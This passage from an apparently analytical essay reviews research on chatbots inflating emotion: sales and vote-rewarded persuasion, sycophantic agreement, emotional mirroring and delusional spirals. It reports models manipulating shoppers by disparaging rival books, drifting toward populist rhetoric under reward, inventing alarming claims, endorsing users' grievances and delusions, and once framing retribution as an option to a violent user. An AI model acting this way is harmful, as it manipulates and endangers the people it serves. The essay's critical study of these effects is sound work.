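The clearest evidence of inflated language comes from an experiment in which researchers told chatbots to promote certain books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 US eBook readers chose a book from a real catalogue, most of them with help from one of five recent language models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored book first, with its original description, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers told the chatbot to make sponsored books much more attractive than the others, 61.2 percent did.

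Three other language models then checked each description for eleven sales strategies. One, "positive amplification", covers superlatives, intensifiers, commands and emotional language that make a book sound more appealing than its catalogue description warrants. Calling a book "deeply moving" or a "must-read" could count. In the basic persuasion condition, the chatbots used this strategy 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others.

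This measure is unusual because it compares wording with facts. Under the coding guide, praise that is proportionate to a book's documented reception doesn't count as amplification. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so on average they merited as much enthusiasm as the rest, and a difference in merit can't explain the difference in enthusiasm. The annotating models flagged amplification somewhat too often (about a fifth of the descriptions they flagged in a test sample weren't amplified by the human standard), but that error is far too small to explain a gap of 96 points.

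However, this measure covers only words, and the closest measure of felt enthusiasm was whether people kept the book or took a dollar instead. After persuasion, 37.6 percent kept the book, compared with 30.3 percent when the chatbot used the original descriptions, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the gushing descriptions had made people much keener on their books, we might expect a clearer difference, though a single choice about a dollar is a crude test.

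It is also unclear whether the gushing affected people's choices. Salvi and colleagues estimated how each strategy related to choice, holding the others constant. The strongest predictor was hedging about unsponsored books, such as warning that a book isn't for everyone. Compared with equal treatment, hedging about all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones was associated with a 20.9-point increase in the chance of choosing a sponsored book. The same comparison for flat, perfunctory descriptions showed an 18.9-point increase. Positive amplification had no significant association with choice, and neither did a separate score for emotional tone.

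The missing association may be a ceiling effect, as the researchers suggest, because nearly every conversation included amplification and few without it were available for comparison. The models also chose their own strategies, so the estimates don't establish causes. But if the estimates are roughly right, a company that trained a chatbot on these sales would teach it to reduce enthusiasm for rival products at least as much as to increase enthusiasm for the company's own. A shopper choosing between five books may pick the promoted one without being excited about it if the other four sound dull.

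### Training to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win votes from simulated voters. They gave the models biographies of US congressional candidates and asked for short campaign statements that were compelling but faithful to the biography. For each candidate, twenty voter characters played by GPT-4o mini compared two statements and voted. El and Zou then trained each model on the statements that won a majority. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the voters said about the statements.

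Another language model checked each statement for populism by judging whether it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The middle column of the table shows how far each trained model's vote share exceeded 50 percent when it competed with its untrained version.

| Model and training | Gain in votes (percentage points) | Statements with charged populist language |
|---|---|---|
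| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winning statements | 2.4 | 30.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 3.0 | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% |
| Llama, trained on winning statements | 4.2 | 24.5% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 4.9 | 25.0% |

Charged language became more common in all four cases, by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. It also increased when El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The relative increases were larger in the repeat, at 14 to 25 percent, compared with 6 to 13 percent in the original. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding models for votes can favour more charged language, even when the models are instructed only to write a faithful and compelling statement.

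The effect is smaller than the paper's abstract might suggest. The abstract reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside a 12.5 percent rise in populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen. The version of Qwen with that rise gained only 2.4 points. Llama gained more votes with a smaller increase in populism, so charged language can't have been the main reason for its success.

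El and Zou counted emotional words but couldn't measure felt emotion, because their voters were simulated. In a separate test, people preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), but El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements on people. The populism test also detects charged language without measuring its strength.

El and Zou also did not ask whether the anger was proportionate. They treat populism as a fault because it often oversimplifies issues and erodes trust without a factual basis. They may be right, but "the system is broken" could fairly describe some systems. In one of their examples, the untrained model's text describes a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models' text describes him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The new wording introduces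 an enemy, so it may replace pride with anger as well as strengthen the emotion.

A second task, writing social media posts about news stories, shows that counting factual errors is a poor way to measure inflation. After training on winning posts and readers' comments, Qwen added figures that weren't in the story in 4.8 percent of its posts, up from 1.7 percent. Llama did so less often after the same training. In one case, a model trained this way wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That error hardly changes how much horror the bombing merits. The post also called the bombing "brutal", a word that could change how readers feel without adding a false figure.

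El and Zou trained each model for only one pass through about a thousand candidates, so their results don't show whether the use of charged language would keep increasing with more training or level off.

### Political persuasion by information

The best evidence against emotional escalation comes from political conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. People rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first study, the models shifted attitudes by about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. Ordinary people shifted them by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3.

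The models seem to have won by making more claims. They wrote messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

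By contrast, the models used fewer words of strong conviction than the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues counted maximizers (such as "completely") and boosters (such as "really"). They cite earlier research in which maximizers helped explain a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders, but in their own study, adjusting for such words didn't reduce the models' advantage. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

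A major limitation is that the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, so the study doesn't show what a model would do if it were free to choose or were trained on changes in attitude. But they chose this instruction because earlier experiments had found it the most effective. This was a kind of selection for attitude change, and it favoured information over other strategies.

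Such a model can still inflate emotion. Words like "completely" add to the intensity a sentence *expresses*, but a plain sentence can also arouse strong emotion. "The intruder has already sold the file to three criminal gangs" contains no intensifier, but it would alarm the shop's customers. If it is false, customers who believe it will worry more than the facts warrant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). A reward for changing attitudes would therefore do little to discourage a model from inventing alarming facts.

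Even 37 true claims could leave someone too worried about data breaches if they all described the danger and none mentioned how rarely customers lose money. Fact-checking each claim would not reveal the problem, because only the selection would be misleading.

### Emotion in a fundraising conversation

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children, and asked people directly about emotion. They again told the model to use facts, this time about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

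The donors also rated their conversation partners on seven features that might explain the donations, including emotional activation. The model scored higher than the fundraisers on all seven. The largest differences were in prompting people to make concrete plans (15 points), building up their commitment (12.6) and giving information about what a donation achieves (10.3), so the difference in emotional activation was no more than about 10 points.

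This is closer to felt emotion than a word count is, and it suggests that a model instructed to give facts can move people more than a professional fundraiser does. The evidence is still weak, since, as the researchers note, people may have rated the model highly on everything because it had convinced them. That would explain why it also scored higher for empathy and for being enjoyable to talk to.

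None of this shows that the donors felt too much. Many may have begun with less concern than the children's situation merits, like Noggle's listener who hears a vivid description of starving children. If the model's claims were true, they may have brought the donors' concern closer to the right level. If the model exaggerated what a small donation could do, it may have given them too much hope rather than too much sadness, and donations alone wouldn't show which.

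About four and a half months after the initial increase in giving, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A model rewarded for a charity's first gifts might therefore learn to behave quite differently from one rewarded for regular giving, just as the shop's chatbot would learn different habits if it were rewarded for subscriptions kept rather than subscriptions sold.

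### Ordinary replies and instructions to persuade

If models used emotion whenever they tried to persuade, telling them to persuade should make emotional appeals much more common. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users. The conversations began with questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Another language model recorded which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply used.

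The models appealed to logic in 68.9 percent of replies when they had no instruction to persuade, and in 77.4 percent when researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible. Framing, which presents facts to favour one view, rose by 18.4 percentage points from about a third of replies. Invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 percent. The models seem to have become pushier, but these changes don't suggest that they simply became more emotional.

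Both changes could still affect whether an emotion is proportionate. Framing can make a small danger stand out, as the shop's urgent notice did, without adding a false belief. A question such as "How much would it matter if a stranger had this address?" might help a worried customer calm down, and a model whose replies no longer include such questions has one less way to correct an overreaction.

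Appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common in people's own comments on the same Reddit posts than in the models' replies, and only 22.6 percent of the human comments appealed to logic. But Poungpeth and colleagues used the ten most upvoted comments on each post, which may not be typical of what people write.

The audit records whether a technique is present, not how strong it is. A gentle expression of regret and a harrowing description of a suicide could both count as one appeal to negative emotion. The labels may also be unreliable for the less common techniques. Two people who labelled a sample of the models' replies agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the average fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally. The users were artificial, so the audit contains no evidence about what people felt. It also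 doesn't compare the replies with what each situation merited.

Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent of replies overall, and appeals to positive emotion were also more common there. This may be appropriate, since someone who is depressed may need encouragement more than someone who wants marketing advice. More emotional language on one topic than on another is therefore evidence of inflation only if the two topics merit the same emotion.

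### Which rewards favour emotion

The results of the book and policy studies seem to conflict. To sell books, models praised them extravagantly and used slightly less analytical language than they did for the other books, but they supplied facts when trying to change political attitudes. Different instructions could explain much of the difference. The subjects also differed, since being moving can make a novel good but usually not a tax policy. Neither study changed the reward while keeping the subject the same, so their results don't show how much the reward matters.

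Other things being equal, the formula for training implies that a reward increases a feature of messages in proportion to the feature's correlation with the reward. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of research on human messages, the correlations with persuasion were six to eight times as large for vivid presentation and for more severe or more likely harms as for intense language. If the same is true of chatbots, rewarding persuasion would encourage vivid descriptions and dire predictions much more than intense wording. An audit that counted words like "catastrophic" could then miss most of the inflation.

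Rewards for sharing may favour emotional words more. Brady and others estimated that each moral-emotional word goes with about 13 percent more shares. Suppose half of a model's posts contain one such word and half contain none, and its developer repeatedly trains it on posts in proportion to their shares. After one round, the proportion with the word would be 1.13 ÷ (1.13 + 1) = 53 percent. After ten rounds, it would be

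1.13¹⁰ ÷ (1.13¹⁰ + 1) = 3.39 ÷ 4.39 = 77 percent.

So a small advantage could produce a large change if training continues. The calculation assumes the advantage stays the same, every round has its full effect and nothing else about the posts changes. But readers might tire of outrage once every post contained it, and the advantage would shrink.

Getting people to act may also require a different approach from changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at moving people to take political action, such as signing a petition. In that research, a conversation's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. So it remains possible that a model rewarded for signatures would become more emotional than one rewarded for agreement, although the fundraising experiment shows that the right sort of facts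 can also move people to act.

(Developers also train chatbots on users' approval, which creates a different incentive, especially when people turn to a chatbot for comfort or companionship.)

### Limits on persuasive models

Telling a model to stick to the facts isn't a reliable safeguard. El and Zou's models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources and still became more populist. Even if such an instruction worked perfectly, it would permit the shop's six accurate texts. So would a rule against irrelevant emotional appeals, since a data breach is a good reason for some worry.

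Restrictions can also depend on the subject. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models to win votes, the company's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They met no similar barrier when training for sales or social media popularity. Such a restriction may prevent some harm, but it would block a model that writes calm campaign statements and allow one that terrifies people into buying a subscription, because it doesn't depend on how much emotion the messages would arouse.

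Disclosure does little to limit the size of an emotional appeal either. In another version of the bookshop, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. People still chose a sponsored book 55.5 percent of the time, not significantly less often than without the warning. The models praised the sponsored books and played down the others much as before, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

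A more direct approach would be to change the reward. The shop could subtract a penalty whenever a reply expressed more worry than the breach warrants. On the earlier invented scale, leaked email addresses warrant worry between 2 and 5. If each point above 5 subtracts the value of two sales, the four replies score as follows.

| Reply | Worry expressed | Subscriptions sold | Penalty | New score |
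|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Concerned | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Urgent | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Panicky | 8 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The concerned reply now does best. The shop gives up one sale in every 100 conversations, which is probably why it would need outside pressure to adopt the penalty.

The main difficulty is that the chatbot could learn to sound calmer while worrying customers just as much. It might drop "ransacked" and add several true stories about people who lost their savings. To prevent this, the shop would have to base the penalty on how worried readers feel, at least for a sample of replies, and check that the score still agrees with readers' reports as the chatbot changes. The shop would also need to set the warranted range separately for each breach. A single limit of 5 would discourage the chatbot from sounding worried enough about stolen passwords, which warrant worry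 of up to 7.

Researchers could use the illustrative audit to test whether a reward escalates emotion. They could train copies of one model on different rewards, such as agreement, sales, shares and later satisfaction, and audit each copy. The sales reward would have escalated emotion if the copy trained on it made readers more worried than the original model did, and inflated it if their worry also rose above the warranted range. Testing the copies after every round of training would show whether the worry levels off, and whether it settles at a level that suits the breach or at the level that sells the most subscriptions.

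## Emotional mirroring and escalation in long chatbot conversations

A chatbot with nothing to sell can still make an emotion too strong by agreeing with it. Suppose the customer who is angry about the online shop's six texts complains about them to a general-purpose chatbot. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, the texts merit anger between 2 and 5, and her anger starts at 3.

1. She writes that the texts were really annoying.
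2. The chatbot replies that she has every right to be angry, because the shop preyed on her fear.
3. She takes this as confirmation from somebody with no stake in the quarrel, and writes that the shop's owners are disgusting.
4. The chatbot generates its next reply from the whole conversation so far (its *context*), which now includes her stronger words as well as its own. It agrees that the owners' behaviour was disgusting.

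*Mirroring* is a reply that takes on the emotional tone of the message it answers. *Escalation* is a rise in emotional intensity over successive messages without new facts to explain it. The customer is angrier than when she started, although she has learned nothing new about what the shop did. She is using the chatbot like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, but the anger in its replies is mostly a copy of her own.

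### When the loop settles and when it grows

A simple model can illustrate how far this might go. Suppose the texts by themselves keep the customer's anger at 3, and each reply adds half of the intensity that the chatbot expressed. If the chatbot always expresses *m* times her intensity, then

her next level of anger = 3 + 0.5 × *m* × her current level.

| Her anger at | Chatbot expresses half her intensity (*m* = 0.5) | Chatbot matches her (*m* = 1) | Chatbot doubles her intensity (*m* = 2) |
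|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second message | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third message | 3.9 | 5.3 | 9 |
| Fourth message | 4.0 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Eventually | 4 | 6 | No limit |

Whether her anger settles depends on the product of the two fractions, here 0.5 × *m*. If the product is below 1, her anger settles at 3 ÷ (1 − product). If it is 1 or more, her anger keeps growing, at least until she reaches the top of the scale or ends the conversation.

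The matching chatbot never sounds angrier than she does, yet it doubles her anger and pushes it above the range the texts merit. So a conversation can inflate an emotion without spiralling out of control, and without the chatbot exaggerating what she said.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that replies add to her anger, since being understood might calm her instead. If each reply reduced her anger by a fifth of the intensity the reply expressed, the matching chatbot would bring her down to 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5. There is much better evidence on what chatbots write than on whether their replies intensify or calm people's anger.

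### How chatbots answer distress

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how GPT-5.6 responds to people who are upset. They gave it 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once instructed to answer as a close friend, and once instructed to answer as a licensed therapist. Two other language models checked the replies for nine kinds of behaviour.

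The replies intensified the user's emotion in 18.6 percent of cases. They more often agreed with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people, and much more often comforted the user or offered another perspective. Chi and colleagues grouped the nine behaviours into soothing, reframing and endorsing. The table shows how the two roles changed the scores for each group, in standard deviations.

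| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing the user | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Offering another perspective | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing the user's view of events | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The "friend" endorsed more than the "therapist" did, mainly because it agreed more with the user's interpretations and moral judgements. Its language wasn't noticeably more heated. A chatbot can therefore inflate anger while sounding calm. If a woman writes that her brother missed her birthday to humiliate her, a gentle reply that accepts this explanation gives her a reason to be much angrier than forgetfulness would merit.

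People who vented in their posts also got more endorsement than people who asked for advice (by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for factors such as post length and topic). That could start a loop, because the people who express the most emotion also get the most agreement. However, the study covered only first replies and didn't measure how anyone felt after reading them. Endorsement was also hard to judge, and two clinically trained annotators agreed only modestly (kappa of 0.40).

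Agreement is sometimes deserved, too. If the brother had said he was ignoring her birthday to humiliate her, agreeing with her would only confirm what she already knew.

### Why users' approval doesn't correct it

Chi and colleagues came close to testing whether people give lower ratings to replies that heighten their emotions. They showed 94 US adults a post and its three replies. Even when asked to look for endorsement, the readers identified, by majority vote, only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained annotators had found. They also rated the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the model without a role.

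These readers were judging replies to strangers. Someone who is angry herself might like agreement even more, although she might also notice when a chatbot misses the point. Either way, training a model on such ratings would do little to prevent endorsement.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company acknowledged that the model had become too eager to please, including by fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI thought the update's new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed, along with other changes.

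This incentive differs from the reward for persuasion. A persuasive chatbot may raise an emotion the user didn't have, whereas one trained to win approval tends to mirror the emotion she already has. This can happen even if nobody wants her to be angry. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear from the episode how much of the problem came from the ratings.

### What earlier messages do to later replies

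In a long conversation, the model responds to much more than the latest message. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier conversations affect agreement. (*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user or flattery of her.) For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' earlier conversations.

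The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that each of these people had. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30 percent of the time. The table shows the estimated change in each model's rate of sycophantic replies, in percentage points, when it had either the full conversation or a *memory profile*, a summary of what the conversation revealed about the student.

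| Model | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

Surprisingly, a short profile summarizing a conversation usually had a larger effect than the conversation itself. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the information in the profile. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations with nothing personal in them, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with the user.

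The study measured agreement rather than emotion, and the students had mostly asked about topics such as coursework and travel. But a person's anger often depends on whether she thinks she was partly to blame. If a man shouts at his flatmate over a broken promise, and a chatbot that has information about him tells him he did nothing wrong, he will probably feel more wronged than he was. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests developers can avoid the effect, at least in this test.

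A model's own earlier replies are also part of the context. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) show how much these replies can matter in an unusual setting, where the model's emotional language is about its own performance. They gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Another model rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10, counting 5 or more as high frustration. Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes ended up writing strings of apologies and crying emojis.

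By the fifth turn, about 80 percent of the model's replies showed high frustration. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with a note that the replies had been omitted, the figure was about 14 percent, so some of the escalation came from the model continuing in the tone it had already set. When they replaced the rejections with neutral prompts such as "Continue", frustration didn't rise at all. The escalation seems to need both outside pressure and a record of the model's earlier replies to it.

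Hiding the replies removed the failed attempts as well as the frustrated wording, so some of the difference may reflect a shorter record of failure. Most other models also hardly reacted. In an eight-turn version of the test, over 70 percent of Gemma's runs showed high frustration, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. And frustration with a puzzle isn't the same as sharing a user's anger. (Soligo and colleagues leave open whether any internal state lies behind the words.)

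In the numerical illustration, a chatbot could become much more inflammatory by carrying over its own tone. Suppose the matching chatbot expresses the customer's current intensity plus half of the intensity it expressed last time. Her anger then rises by 1.5 with every message, from 3 to 4.5, 6, 7.5 and beyond, instead of settling at 6, even though the chatbot responds just as strongly to her latest message as before.

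### Influence in both directions

The best evidence about real conversations comes from people whom chatbots apparently harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 391,000 messages from 19 users. They came through a survey of people who felt chatbots had harmed them psychologically, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The researchers left out conversations that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can show what happens in a delusional spiral but not how often one occurs.

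Strong emotions were common in the logs, and the chatbots often mirrored them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, though people already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer anyway.

Spirals can inflate pleasant emotions as well as anger. In 37.5 percent of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having great or even cosmic significance. An amateur's theory of physics may merit some pride, but not the elation someone would feel after overturning a science.

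The replies to violent thoughts are the most alarming. Users expressed such thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind them about 60 percent of the time but discouraged violence only 17 percent of the time. (Moore and colleagues say in most places that the chatbots *encouraged* violence 33 percent of the time, but in another they say 17 percent.) One user wanted to kill people who worked at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and presented retribution as an option if he still wanted it afterwards.

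His rage was intense, but the main problem was that it was the wrong kind of emotion, because nobody had killed anyone. A calmer reply that still accepted that the killing had happened would not have corrected that. In many of the cases, a false belief similarly makes a very strong emotion seem proportionate to the person who feels it.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 such users to estimate how delusional messages influence later ones. In its statistical model, each delusional message immediately affects the odds that a later message will be delusional, and that effect then fades. The half-life in the table is the number of turns it takes for the effect to fall by half. The last column gives the factor by which the average accumulated effect multiplies the odds.

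| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but less than a quarter of that effect remains one turn later. The chatbot's own messages have a weaker initial effect on its later replies, but about three quarters of that effect remains after each turn, so the effects of successive messages add up. On average, this roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion.

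The results fit the idea that the user starts a spiral and the chatbot keeps it going. They also fit what Soligo and colleagues found when they hid Gemma's earlier replies. If this is right, chatbots copying their users is only the smaller part of the problem.

Mehta and colleagues also compared this model, in which the user and chatbot influence each other, with one in which the chatbot never influences the user. The two-way model fitted the data much better, but this shows only that the chatbot's messages helped predict the user's later ones. The same pattern could appear if both were responding to something else, such as a story they were writing together. An experiment could settle whether the chatbot influences the user, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

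The study also tracks belief rather than emotion. A customer's anger might build in a similar loop, but it could fade faster than a belief, since she may calm down overnight without changing her mind about the shop.

### Replies that stay flat

Chatbots can also fail by not responding to rising emotion at all. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who became steadily more hostile while discussing something morally questionable. They based the characters on 298 existing dialogues and tested GPT-4o and four smaller models.

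One recurring failure is called *escalation mismatch*. In one example, the user bursts out that some people are weak and irresponsible, and the chatbot tells the user to consult a doctor. In another pattern, the chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word while the user gets more provocative. Even GPT-4o, which did best overall, scored lower on empathy (7.4 out of 10) than on respectful tone (8.4).

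These flat replies look like the opposite of mirroring, but both fail to notice that the conversation has changed. However, the researchers scripted the users' escalation in five stages, so the users would have become more hostile even if the chatbot had answered perfectly. The study therefore can't show that flat replies make people angrier or that better ones calm them down. The models are also fairly old, and it was GPT-4o that scored the replies. (A check with Gemini 2.5 gave similar rankings.)

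### Ordinary conversations

Most people who talk to chatbots about their feelings don't spiral. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved uses such as emotional support, advice and companionship. Anthropic found that users' language in those conversations became slightly more positive on average from beginning to end. If mirroring usually made people more upset, we would expect their language to become more negative.

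This is somewhat reassuring, but averages can hide a small group who get worse. People also tend to start such conversations when they feel unusually bad, so many would have cheered up anyway. And a user may sound more positive because they have become more confident that everyone else is to blame.

OpenAI and MIT researchers followed about a thousand people for four weeks. Deng and colleagues report that heavy use of the chatbot was associated with greater loneliness and dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use them, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Loneliness and dependence are also different from emotional escalation, since a person can rely on a chatbot every evening without her emotions getting stronger.

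The newer study by Chi and colleagues fits the milder picture. More than two thirds of GPT-5.6's replies normalized or explained the person's reaction, or offered a different interpretation of events, while fewer than a fifth intensified the emotion. But even a small risk matters when so many people face it. Chi and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of US adults had used language models for mental health support. If one in a thousand of them got into a damaging spiral, that would be tens of thousands of people.

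None of these studies measured proportion. Researchers could measure it by adapting the illustrative audit so that people discuss quarrels of differing seriousness with a chatbot that mirrors their emotions or one that doesn't. The quarrels could all be fairly mild, so the experiment needn't endanger anybody.

### When matching someone's tone helps

Refusing to match a user's tone can be unkind and inaccurate. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) gives the example of a woman who spent a long time planning a day at an amusement park before her boyfriend cancelled to see his friends. A reply telling her not to be too disappointed and to stay positive scores badly, while a good reply is subdued and acknowledges that this sort of letdown hurts.

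The good reply works because her disappointment is in proportion to what happened. She had put effort into the plan and lost something she was looking forward to. Matching her tone acknowledges that this mattered, whereas cheerfulness would imply that it didn't. If she had shrugged off something serious, such as her boyfriend taking her savings, the best reply might be more emotional than her message.

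The paper distinguishes attunement from simple mirroring because an attuned reply is also sensitive to the situation. This is the right distinction for proportion. A chatbot that always matches the user's intensity will sound as upset about a cancelled outing as about a stolen pension if the user does, because its tone depends on the user's reaction and not on what happened.

Matching can also help when an emotion is too strong, if it makes the person more willing to listen. Someone who is furious about a rude email may ignore a chatbot that begins by explaining why the email wasn't so bad. It could start by acknowledging that the email was rude, then ask whether the sender might have been in a hurry. Chi and colleagues' "therapist" shows that this combination is possible, since it soothed more and endorsed less than the model did by default. The numerical illustration would miss this benefit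 because it assumes that every emotional reply intensifies the emotion.

It is reasonable for a chatbot to share the kind of emotion a user expresses when the facts support it, but not to copy its intensity. The chatbot can call a cancelled outing disappointing without calling it a betrayal, even if the user does.

### Ways to interrupt the loop

Deng and colleagues recommend *affective stance tracking*, which means detecting shifts in a user's emotion and adapting to them. A chatbot could score the emotional intensity of each message and respond differently when the scores rise, perhaps by asking what has happened since the last message. Tools such as GAUGE might help with the chatbot's own messages by looking for replies that resemble harmful ones.

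Tracking intensity isn't enough to detect escalation, because a rise may be justified. If the customer goes from 3 to 6 after discovering that the shop also sold her phone number to advertisers, the increase may be proportionate to what she learned. The software would also have to record new facts and judge whether they explain the rise. Software that looks for rises would still miss a user who arrives at 9 over something trivial and stays there.

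Another approach is to check the replies instead of the user. Chi and colleagues propose looking for strong endorsement before a reply goes out, and adding another perspective where appropriate. This can catch calm replies that accept a doubtful interpretation. But nobody has yet shown that it works without making chatbots evasive with people who really have been wronged.

A third possibility is to limit what the model carries over. Hiding Gemma's earlier replies greatly reduced its frustration, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest being careful with instructions to personalize. A chatbot could keep the facts a user has given, such as the six texts the customer received, and drop its own earlier verdicts, such as calling the owners disgusting. Users can do something similar by starting a new conversation and describing the events neutrally, although a memory profile may partly defeat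 this.

Training can also prevent some loops from starting. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of replies, each with a frustrated reply and a preferable calm one. The average share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. But when they made the trained model continue from a reply that was already very distressed, 38 percent of its continuations still showed high frustration. A test that only examines first replies would miss this weakness. Mehta and colleagues likewise argue that evaluations should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

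Regulators have started to address emotional conversations directly. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

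A break could interrupt a loop by giving the user time to calm down, but it wouldn't help much if the chatbot resumed from the same heated context the next day. A rule about extreme emotions addresses intensity, not proportion. It could flag a widower whose overwhelming grief fits his loss and miss the customer whose anger has risen from 3 to 6 because a chatbot kept agreeing with her. A provider might offer the widower company or a crisis line number, but the customer would be better served by a chatbot that asked, around the third message, whether the shop had done anything else.
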